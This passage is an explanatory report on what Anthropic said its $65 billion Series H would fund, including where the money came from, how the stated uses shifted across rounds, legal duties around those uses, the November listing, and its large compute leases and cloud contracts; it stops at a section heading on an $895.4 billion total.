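# What Anthropic said its $65 billion Series H would pay for, and how its spending divides between compute and research

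## What did Anthropic say the $65 billion was for?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out office tasks. Customers pay for Claude directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term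 benefit.

Anthropic, as a private company, raised money by selling stakes to investors in rounds, which start-ups label with successive letters. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which is the value of the whole company including the new money. Investors therefore valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the investment, and their $65 billion bought about 6.7% of the company. Few companies reach a Series H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) compares the round with that of the defence company Anduril, which had raised $5 billion in its own Series H two weeks earlier. Quartz reported that OpenAI's most recent round had valued that company at $852 billion.

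In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* explains the term as an estimate of annual revenue based on a short recent period. A company that took in $3.9 billion in one month could report a run rate of about $47 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. Run-rate revenue differs from the revenue in Anthropic's accounts, which was $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

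Compute means the chips, data centres and power that a company uses to develop and run AI models, whether it owns or rents them. Research compute is the part used for training, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output is good, and for the experiments and safety studies around it. The rest is serving compute, which is used for inference for customers, meaning producing an answer each time somebody sends Claude a request. Safety research is the work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Interpretability is the branch of safety research that studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, which is hard to know because nobody writes the model's internal numbers by hand.

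### The wording of 28 May

Anthropic described the uses of the money in one sentence, in the second paragraph of the announcement. It wrote that the money "is expected to" do three things: advance its research on safety and interpretability, "expand compute" because customers want more of Claude, and "scale the products and partnerships" that those customers depend on.

Anthropic gave no amount or percentage for any of the three uses, set no date for spending the money, and did not promise to report how it was spent. The sentence is consistent with safety research getting $10 billion or $100 million. The phrase "is expected to" also makes it a forecast, and does not identify who expects it.

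The three uses also overlap. Safety researchers need chips for their experiments, so a dollar that expands compute may also advance safety research. Anthropic said it was expanding compute to meet customer demand, which suggests the new capacity would be used to run Claude for customers. But when it announced its previous round in February, Anthropic (2026) said that it trains and runs Claude on a mix of chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and matches each job to the chips that suit it best. The May announcement therefore does not establish how much of the new capacity would go to customers and how much to research.

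The rest of the announcement is mostly about growth. Anthropic devoted one paragraph to the memory makers that joined the round and another to its recent compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and SpaceX. Safety research does not come up again, either in the company's text or in the quotations from four of the lead investors, and the one clause on safety and interpretability includes no project, team or target. This is weak evidence about spending, because a company addressing investors and customers has good reason to emphasize demand.

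In a separate quotation, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, described the money's purpose differently from the list. He first said that the company works to improve "tools like Claude Code and Cowork". Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, and Cowork, which came out in January 2026, applies the same abilities to other office work. He then said the money would help Anthropic meet "historic demand" from customers, stay "at the research frontier" and get Claude into more workplaces. Staying at the research frontier most naturally means building models as capable as any rival's. It may also include safety research, but Rao did not mention safety.

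At least one news report combined the two passages. According to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*, Rao said the money would go toward safety research, computing capacity and the expansion of products like Claude Code and Cowork. That version presents the company's expectation as the finance chief's plan, omits interpretability and partnerships, and lists two products that Rao named as work in progress as uses of the funding. Quartz printed Rao's sentence about the money as it appears in the release. The Decoder's error is small, but it matters to anyone who wants to hold a particular person to the safety pledge, because the announcement attributes that pledge to Anthropic as a company and not to any named officer.

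### Whose money it was

Anthropic wrote that the $65 billion included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers", the very large cloud computing companies, and that $5 billion of this came from Amazon. The remaining $50 billion came from other investors. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Dozens of others joined, including the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek.

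Anthropic did not name the source of the other $10 billion from hyperscalers. Google is the most likely source, based partly on two deals from April. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would invest $10 billion immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. In the same week, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion at the same valuation and up to $20 billion more later, according to Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026).

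Amazon's accounts suggest that its money in the Series H was separate from that first $5 billion, although Roytburd matched the two. EconoTimes, citing the company's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G stock and $5 billion of Series H stock between April and June. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* gives the same $10 billion total. The price also fits. The February round valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, so the April payment would have bought Series G stock. The Series H purchase then looks like the first $5 billion of the later $20 billion, and Amazon recorded $15 billion still available under a facility of that size.

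Google's numbers follow the same pattern. The second-quarter accounts of its parent, Alphabet (2026), list $20 billion of future funding for one private company, payable in stages as that company meets operational and financial milestones through 2030. If that company is Anthropic, the $30 billion promised in April had shrunk by $10 billion before the end of June, which matches the missing sum. The same accounts also show that the original cost of Alphabet's stakes in private companies rose from $28.4 billion to $47.6 billion in six months, close to the $20 billion increase that two payments of $10 billion would produce.

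This is still an inference, because Alphabet does not name the company and the cost line covers all its private holdings of that type. Microsoft could have supplied part of the $10 billion, since only "a portion" of an earlier investment by Microsoft and Nvidia went into the February round. But Google's figures alone account for the whole amount.

Nearly a quarter of the $65 billion was money that cloud companies had promised before the round, and Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic compute. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus and found that Google's later instalments depend on revenue targets and Amazon's on units of capacity. The thresholds are redacted in the public copies.

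Earlier reports had described a smaller round of $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal*. Quartz reported that investors wanted to put in far more than Anthropic planned to raise. One institution that was ready to invest up to $5 billion could not get a meeting with Rao. Quartz also said the planned raise was for computing infrastructure and did not mention safety research. If these accounts are right, the $65 billion total at least partly reflects how much investors were willing to provide, and is not simply the sum of three budgets that Anthropic had already worked out.

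### Why the memory makers joined

Three of the investors, Micron of the United States and Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, make computer memory. Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners" and linked them to the second of its three uses for the money, writing that the relationships would help it expand compute reliably and at the pace its customers need.

An AI chip is of little use unless memory can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, the specialised type that does this, is in heavy demand. When Micron announced its agreement with Anthropic in June 2026, Reuters reported that AI developers were racing to secure components for increasingly expensive data centres, and that memory makers wanted a share of the spending. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, called memory and storage "central to how efficiently we can train and serve Claude".

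The Micron agreement shows that such a partnership can involve more than money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Micron want to co-design AI memory architecture*, the two companies will design memory systems for AI together, and Micron will supply its data-centre products over several years. Micron will also roll out Claude among its own staff, and it invested in the Series H. Neither company disclosed how much Micron invested or how much memory Anthropic will buy, and The Next Web warns that any estimate would be guesswork.

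Samsung may have had a further motive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* reported that the investment was expected to help Samsung get a deal to design or manufacture AI chips for Anthropic. Samsung also reportedly paid the most of the three. Financial News (2026), citing industry sources, put its investment at several trillion won (a trillion won is somewhat less than a billion dollars).

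Herald Business' *Circular-trading concerns raised* describes a familiar criticism of these investments, that money a supplier invests in Anthropic may come back to the supplier as orders for memory. Such a loop can make demand look stronger than it is, because the seller has paid for part of its own sales. The objection has some force, and it applies to Amazon and Google on a larger scale. It does not show that the demand is false, because Anthropic needs memory whoever its shareholders are. It does bear on the stated uses of the round, since money from a company that sells Anthropic chips or capacity comes with an expectation, and in Micron's case a contract, that Anthropic will buy from it. No safety research group held a comparable position among the investors.

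### How the list changed from earlier rounds

Anthropic had published similar sentences with its two previous rounds, the Series F of September 2025 and the Series G of February 2026.

| Round | Announced | Raised | Post-money valuation | Stated uses, in Anthropic's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Capacity to meet enterprise demand; safety research; international expansion |
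| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Frontier research; product development; infrastructure |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Safety and interpretability research; compute to meet demand; products and partnerships |

Safety research moved the most. It was second on the list in September, missing in February and first in May. The February list, for the Series G, may have included it under "frontier research", since Anthropic (2025) had described its frontier research in the Series F announcement as "including pioneering alignment and interpretability work" (alignment is the effort to make a model's goals match what people intend). Still, Anthropic chose not to name safety research in February, and the only mention of safety in that text is praise from an investor. Rao's February quotation, much like the one in May, was about products and models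 for business customers.

Only the Series H announcement lists interpretability as a use of the money. The September text contains the word "interpretable", but to describe the systems Anthropic wants to build.

Anthropic listed more computing capacity as a use of the money in all three rounds, calling it "capacity" in the Series F, "infrastructure expansions" in the Series G and "compute" in the Series H. In September and May, it gave customer demand as the reason. Only the Series F list included international expansion. The Series G and Series H lists both included product development, and the Series H list added partnerships.

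Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic listed the uses in order of priority, and a company can put its smallest expense first. Safety research went from second to unmentioned to first in these lists within nine months, which looks more like a choice of emphasis than a record of changing budgets.

Anthropic also used more cautious wording in May. In September and February it wrote that the investment "will" expand, deepen or fuel the things on its list, but in May it wrote that the funding "is expected to" do so. It listed safety research first in that same sentence. Timing may partly explain the softer wording, though this is a guess. On 1 June, four days after the announcement, Anthropic said that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and companies in that position tend to be careful with statements about the future.

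## Is the money set aside for these uses, and has it been spent?

On 30 September 2026, four months after announcing the Series H, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, roughly twice the $65 billion it had raised in that round. By most ways of counting, it had spent little or none of the new money. The reports on its accounts mention no separate fund for safety research, compute or products, and Anthropic did not promise one in May.

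### One pool of money

A company normally pays salaries, chip rent and its other bills from accounts that hold both investors' money and customers' payments. Once a dollar from the Series H has arrived, it is no different from a dollar that a customer paid for Claude. Anthropic's accountants could label it, but the label would be a bookkeeping choice and would not show what Anthropic did differently because of the round.

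Suppose a small AI company takes in $30 million a year from customers and spends $10 million of it on research and $20 million on servers. It then raises $10 million from investors, announces that the new money will pay for research, and spends it on research as promised. That frees the $10 million of customer revenue that used to pay for research, and the company uses it to rent more servers. Research spending is still $10 million, but server spending has risen to $30 million. The company can truthfully say it spent the whole round on research, although the round's only effect was to add servers.

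A better test is whether total research spending rose above what it would have been without the round. Even the company can only estimate what it would have spent otherwise. The nearest substitute is the growth of each kind of spending, but this is a rough guide because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that research spending would probably have risen anyway.

Funders can tie money to a purpose. A donor to a university can restrict a gift to cancer research, for example, and the university must then account for it separately. Lenders do something similar when they pay only certain kinds of bills. Anthropic has such an arrangement with the chip company Broadcom, whose money can pay for chips but not for, say, a sales team. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, that go towards Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due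 in cash.

Even a loan tied to rent frees other money, because the cash that would have paid the rent can now go elsewhere. A restriction raises spending on a purpose only when the restricted sum is larger than what the company would have spent on it anyway. If Anthropic already planned to spend $2 billion a year on safety research, a $1 billion fund reserved for safety would not have to increase that spending.

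### What a stated use obliges a company to do

The Series H was a private sale of shares, and US securities rules do not require a private company to publish a breakdown of how it will use the money from such a sale. The press release was Anthropic's only public statement on the subject at the time. The investors also signed purchase agreements, which often include a clause, usually a broad one, on how the money will be used. The reports on Anthropic's contracts do not describe such a clause for the Series H. If there is one, the investors could enforce it, but not the public.

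Fraud law applies to private sales. An executive who told investors that their money would go to safety research while planning to spend it on something else could be liable. A company that honestly changes its plans has not committed fraud. The sentence of 28 May would be especially hard to prove false because it is a forecast without amounts or dates.

The rules for a public offering are stricter. Item 504 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires a company to state in its prospectus the main purposes for which it intends to use the proceeds, and the approximate amount for each. But a company with no specific plan for a significant part of the money may say so and explain why it is raising the money. A company may also reserve the right to change the uses if it describes what might cause a change and what the alternatives would be.

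*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an analysis of the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic intends to use the proceeds of its listing for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. It gives no amount for either and reports no mention of safety research, though a summary may leave one out. By Zinner's account, Anthropic told the public less about the purpose of the listing than it had volunteered in a press release about the Series H, even though the rules for a listing are stricter.

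After a first public offering, a company must state in its periodic reports how much of the proceeds it has spent and on what, until it has accounted for all of the money. It must also describe any material change from the uses given in the prospectus. Anthropic's first such report should be its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. The standard categories include buildings, equipment, repayment of debt and working capital. Researchers' salaries and rented chips could both fall under working capital, so the report may not separate them. The requirement covers only money raised in the public offering, not the Series H.

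Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little to determine any particular budget. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the shares were priced, restates the directors' duty to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, so they must weigh the safe development of AI when they decide what to fund. Delaware law, which governs the company, sets no minimum for any of these interests. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. A board could probably meet that standard whether it gave safety research 1% of the budget or 20%.

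Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who felt misled by the May announcement could not. While Anthropic was private, the stockholders who sued needed to own at least 2% of the shares between them, worth about $19 billion at the Series H valuation. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. The listing therefore made it much easier for stockholders to sue, but did not improve their chances of winning. Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, but the report need not include a safety budget.

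In practice, the board makes this choice. According to Zinner, four of its seven directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. People who bought shares in November therefore cannot outvote the founders and the trust to raise or cut spending on safety.

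Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first version of the prospectus, that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. If that is right, the directors may be willing to fund more safety work than the prospectus suggests. But this is one reader's judgment of tone, and it gives no one a right to demand the spending.

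### How much of the round was left

*Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the company's liquidity on 30 September 2026 at $146.6 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same total. Excluding the credit, which Anthropic had not borrowed, the company held about $131.9 billion.

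Anthropic's day-to-day business had not been reducing that balance. Operating cash flow is the cash a business takes in from its operations, mainly from customers, minus the cash it spends on them, and it excludes money from investors. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operating cash flow was positive $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with negative $2 billion in the same months of 2025. The first-half figure was $3.9 billion, which leaves about $2.7 billion for July to September, the first full quarter after the Series H.

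Operating cash flow also excludes purchases of equipment and buildings, and the Series H may have paid for some of those. Mowshowitz's count includes any such purchases, because it compares all the money Anthropic has raised with all the money left. He puts the total raised at about $141 billion and the amount on hand at $131 billion. By his count, then, the company had used about $10 billion since its founding, beyond what customers paid it.

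The first uncertainty in that calculation is the date of the $131 billion figure. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 October, when the latest published accounts ended in June, so the figure probably describes 30 June. The September balance was almost the same, but if Anthropic took in more investment over the summer, the gap by September would be wider than $10 billion.

The other is the total raised, which Sacra puts at only about $125 billion, less than Anthropic had in the bank. A company can hold more than its investors put in if its business has generated enough cash, but the $6.6 billion from 2026 would not quite cover the difference, even before subtracting the cash Anthropic used up in earlier years. Sacra's total therefore probably leaves something out. The missing money may be the $15 billion that Google and Amazon agreed to invest in April, between the two big rounds, which would close most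 of the gap between Sacra's total and Mowshowitz's. Neither source confirms this, but the possibility makes Mowshowitz's figure more plausible than Sacra's.

How much of the $10 billion came from the Series H depends on the rule for matching money to bills:

- If Anthropic spent its oldest money first, it had used none of the Series H. The $10 billion came from earlier rounds, and the September balance covered the $65 billion twice over.
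- If each round contributed in proportion to its size, the Series H supplied 46% of the $10 billion, or about $4.6 billion. That is 7% of the round.
- If the whole $10 billion came from the Series H, Anthropic had used 15% of the round and still had $55 billion of it. This is very unlikely, because the company was using up cash well before May 2026.

A company that wanted to claim faster progress in spending its Series H could pay its bills from that money and let customers' payments build up in the bank. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan, so it could have labelled a large part of that sum as Series H spending without doing anything differently. Its bank balance would be the same under either label, so the net figure is more informative.

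Anthropic has spent tens of billions of dollars this year, but revenue has covered nearly all of it. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the company "has spent very little money" is true only of investors' money.

The Series H may also have helped Anthropic expand compute, one of the stated uses, while most of the money stayed in the bank. Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it, as Zinner notes, and a supplier is more likely to accept a large order from a customer that can show it has the cash. Safety research benefits much less from unspent money, because it advances only when somebody pays for people and chips to do it.

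### Why a $104 billion loss did not drain the cash

Anthropic recorded a net loss of $104 billion over the same nine months in which its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash. Most of the loss came from convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), which Anthropic had issued to raise part of its money.

As a simplified example, suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, when each share is worth $100. The shares then rise to $300. The note is now worth about $3 billion, because the investor can exchange it for shares worth that much. If the company carries the note in its accounts at its current value, it must show a debt of $3 billion instead of $1 billion and record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nobody anything. When the investor converts the note, the company issues 10 million new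 shares and the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each now owns a smaller fraction of a more valuable company.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which made its convertible notes far more valuable. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss to changes in the value of these notes and similar financing instruments. Most of this came in the first six months, when convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), which reports an interview with an analyst at the data firm PitchBook. The Series H added $65 billion to Anthropic's funds, but it also contributed to the loss by setting a higher price for the company's shares.

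The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $1.26 billion over the nine months, much smaller than the net loss. These reports do not itemize the remaining net loss of about $8.5 billion, which came mostly from the first half.

Even the operating loss overstates the cash that the business used. Stock-based pay counts as an expense, but no cash leaves the company. The same is true of about $2 billion in third-quarter charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. These items help explain how Anthropic could have positive operating cash flow despite an operating loss. The timing of payments may also have helped, since customers paying early or bills falling due later would temporarily raise the cash balance.

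Zinner reports that part of Amazon's stake came from notes that converted into shares when Anthropic went public. Those notes no longer exist, so they cannot cause further losses of this kind, however high the share price goes.

### The November listing

Anthropic added a much larger sum to the pool in November. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, which comes to $81.3 billion. Some of that money went to existing stockholders, who were selling some of the shares. The underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November. The same day, Anthropic sold shares privately to seven technology companies at the same price.

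| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main offering, new shares | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Main offering, existing shares | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | Selling stockholders |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private sale | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.5 billion | |

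About 98% of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic and 2% to selling stockholders. Including the option and the private sale, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before costs. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, but shareholders' gain brought Anthropic no cash.

In the amendment of 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A day later it was selling 155 million more at a higher price, for a total of $79.4 billion. All the extra shares came from the company, not from existing stockholders. Anthropic is unlikely to have found at least $17 billion of new spending needs overnight. It raised more because investors were willing to buy more shares at a higher price, much as they reportedly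 had been in May.

Zinner treats $12.5 billion of the $117 billion as earlier commitments turned into cash. Google paid about $10 billion in the private sale, which cut the further investment Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chip maker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that promise. Anthropic gained from the exchange because it no longer has to meet conditions to get that money, but its new funding was closer to $105 billion.

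Google still had $20 billion available for Anthropic before the listing. Alphabet's second-quarter accounts show the same sum for an unnamed private company, which makes it more likely that Google supplied the unattributed $10 billion in the Series H.

The listing would raise Anthropic's cash and short-term investments from the September balance to about $249 billion, not counting what it earned and spent in between. The Series H equals about a quarter of that. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, more than the whole round.

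## What does "expand compute" buy?

Expanding compute mostly means paying to use machines that belong to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. It also had purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity. Neither becomes an expense until the capacity arrives, so most of what Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute is not yet in its costs.

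### Clouds, leased chips and Anthropic Direct

The simplest arrangement is to rent from a cloud company, which owns and runs the building and the chips. Anthropic sends its work there and usually promises to spend a minimum amount over several years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply compute this way, as does SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centres.

Anthropic can also lease the chips themselves. Its main chip leases run for five years and involve Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Leased chips still need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity.

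Anthropic Direct is the company's name for combining leased chips with data centres dedicated to its own work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, explains that partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the capacity. A site can take chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, so Anthropic can commit to the building first and wait to see which chips it needs. It hopes to save money in the long run and to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

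The approach began with a plan to spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere with the developer Fluidstack, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). The first site opened in 2026. In June, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases totalling over a gigawatt and had discussed having Google guarantee the rent.

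A guarantee matters because the developers borrow to build. A signed lease shows a bank where the repayments will come from, but the bank must also believe that the tenant will still be paying years later. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project. Broadcom conditionally backed much of the borrowing for chips in case Anthropic stopped paying, and Google did the same for the borrowing for buildings in case Fluidstack stopped paying. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. Other investors have since joined them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* describes a venture that the Australian investment group Macquarie announced in August with GIC, one of the Series H investors.

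Anthropic avoids most of the construction cost but takes on long obligations. Global Data Center Hub reports that some power and data-centre contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with prices that rise every year and uncapped fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. Some sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. A 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips. If Anthropic left, a lender could move the chips to another customer far more easily than the power plant.

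### What a gigawatt is

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies measure data centres by the power they can draw because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. When Anthropic announced its first SpaceX deal in May, it described more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 1,400 watts per chip, so a gigawatt would run about 730,000 chips. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so gigawatts are only a loose guide to computing ability.

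Epoch AI's figures show about $35 billion of debt for a little over a gigawatt of TPU systems, and $15.2 billion of loans for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or nearly $11 billion per gigawatt. Together that is around $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, most of it for chips. The full cost is probably higher, since borrowing rarely covers everything.

At that price, the whole Series H would build about 1.4 gigawatts. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, rising to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Building the capacity added between 2025 and 2028 would cost roughly $600 billion. Renting it spreads the cost over many years and leaves most of the borrowing to others.

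This capacity takes time to build. Developers need land, a power supply, transformers and cooling, and chip makers sell much of their output in advance. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Rao said in an interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that nobody can buy a gigawatt and have it delivered the following week.

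### The main contracts

Anthropic owes its three big cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The cloud amounts in the table come from that article, which took them from the 2 November filing. The dates and the Broadcom information come from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which draws on Reuters' account of a confidential draft. The exit terms for the clouds come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026).

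| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | As above, or for certain blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
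| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum it promised, it pays Google the difference, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. But Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers capacity. A late data centre therefore delays both the payments and the work Anthropic had planned to do there.

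Amazon's contract dates from April 2026. Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years and secure up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2026. It was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The $110 billion minimum almost certainly does not pay for all 5 gigawatts. That would be $22 billion per gigawatt for up to a decade of use, about half of what Epoch AI's figures suggest a gigawatt costs to build. Amazon's chips may be cheaper than Google's, but if Amazon delivers all 5 gigawatts, Anthropic will probably pay it well over the minimum.

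The agreements with Google and Broadcom also cover 5 gigawatts. InterCapital, an investment firm, says one of them covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that Broadcom will supply from 2027 through 2031. The rest presumably comes through Google's cloud. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft to $114.5 billion in the prospectus of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. Microsoft's rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion.

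Broadcom's $42 billion of notes could cover about a quarter of the lease payments, with each note replacing a rent payment. Rijo found that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a breach. At 9%, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of rent paid this way would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The notes let Anthropic use the chips before it has the money for them, but at an interest rate well above what a large, established company would normally pay.

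SpaceX's contract changed the most. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the original terms from SpaceX's prospectus in May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either party could end the contract on 90 days' notice. That covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Anthropic was paying around $3,850 a month for each, or a little over $5 an hour. The total would have been about $45 billion.

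By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that the monthly price will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can still leave on 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If the companies gave notice at the first opportunity, the deal would end by early June. Six months at the full price, from December to May, would cost $18.6 billion. The total would reach $120.5 billion only if both companies stayed for the full term.

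SpaceX can also end the contract. Musk wrote that the short term was SpaceX's idea, and the company told regulators it could easily find other customers for the capacity because AI chips were scarce. This is the easiest contract for Anthropic to drop or lose.

Anthropic also has several smaller deals. Almazora reports that AMD is to supply capacity worth more than $20 billion. Lambda and Nscale, which specialise in renting out AI chips, have contracts too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitment to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, at about $11.6 billion.

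### When the supplier owns shares

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell Anthropic compute, own a stake in it, use Claude, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Forlini warns that a supplier short of chips might serve its own AI products first, and that suppliers can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

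The suppliers have little say as shareholders. Most of their shares are non-voting, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed on 17 November, so their influence comes from the contracts.

The money that compute suppliers put into the Series H would cover only a small part of what Anthropic owes them. If the $10 billion that Anthropic left unattributed came from Google, then Google and Amazon together invested $15 billion in the round. Anthropic owes them at least $231.3 billion for compute, which is more than $15 for every dollar invested. Over the longer term, Amazon could invest up to $25 billion under its April deal, according to GeekWire. That would cover at most 23% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Customers, lenders and other investors have to supply the rest.

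So the suppliers' money works more like a discount on a very large order than like the funding for it. But the $50 billion from everyone else is a better measure of what investors thought Anthropic was worth, because Amazon and Google also wanted to sell it computing power. Amazon was betting on demand for its data centres as much as on Anthropic or OpenAI, since it had made a similar arrangement with OpenAI two months before its April deal, with $50 billion of investment and a $100 billion cloud contract.

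Nobody can see all of these ties in one place. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which are named in both. Akamai disclosed its contract, for instance, but the prospectus does not name Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differ by $15.7 billion.

### The $895.4 billion total

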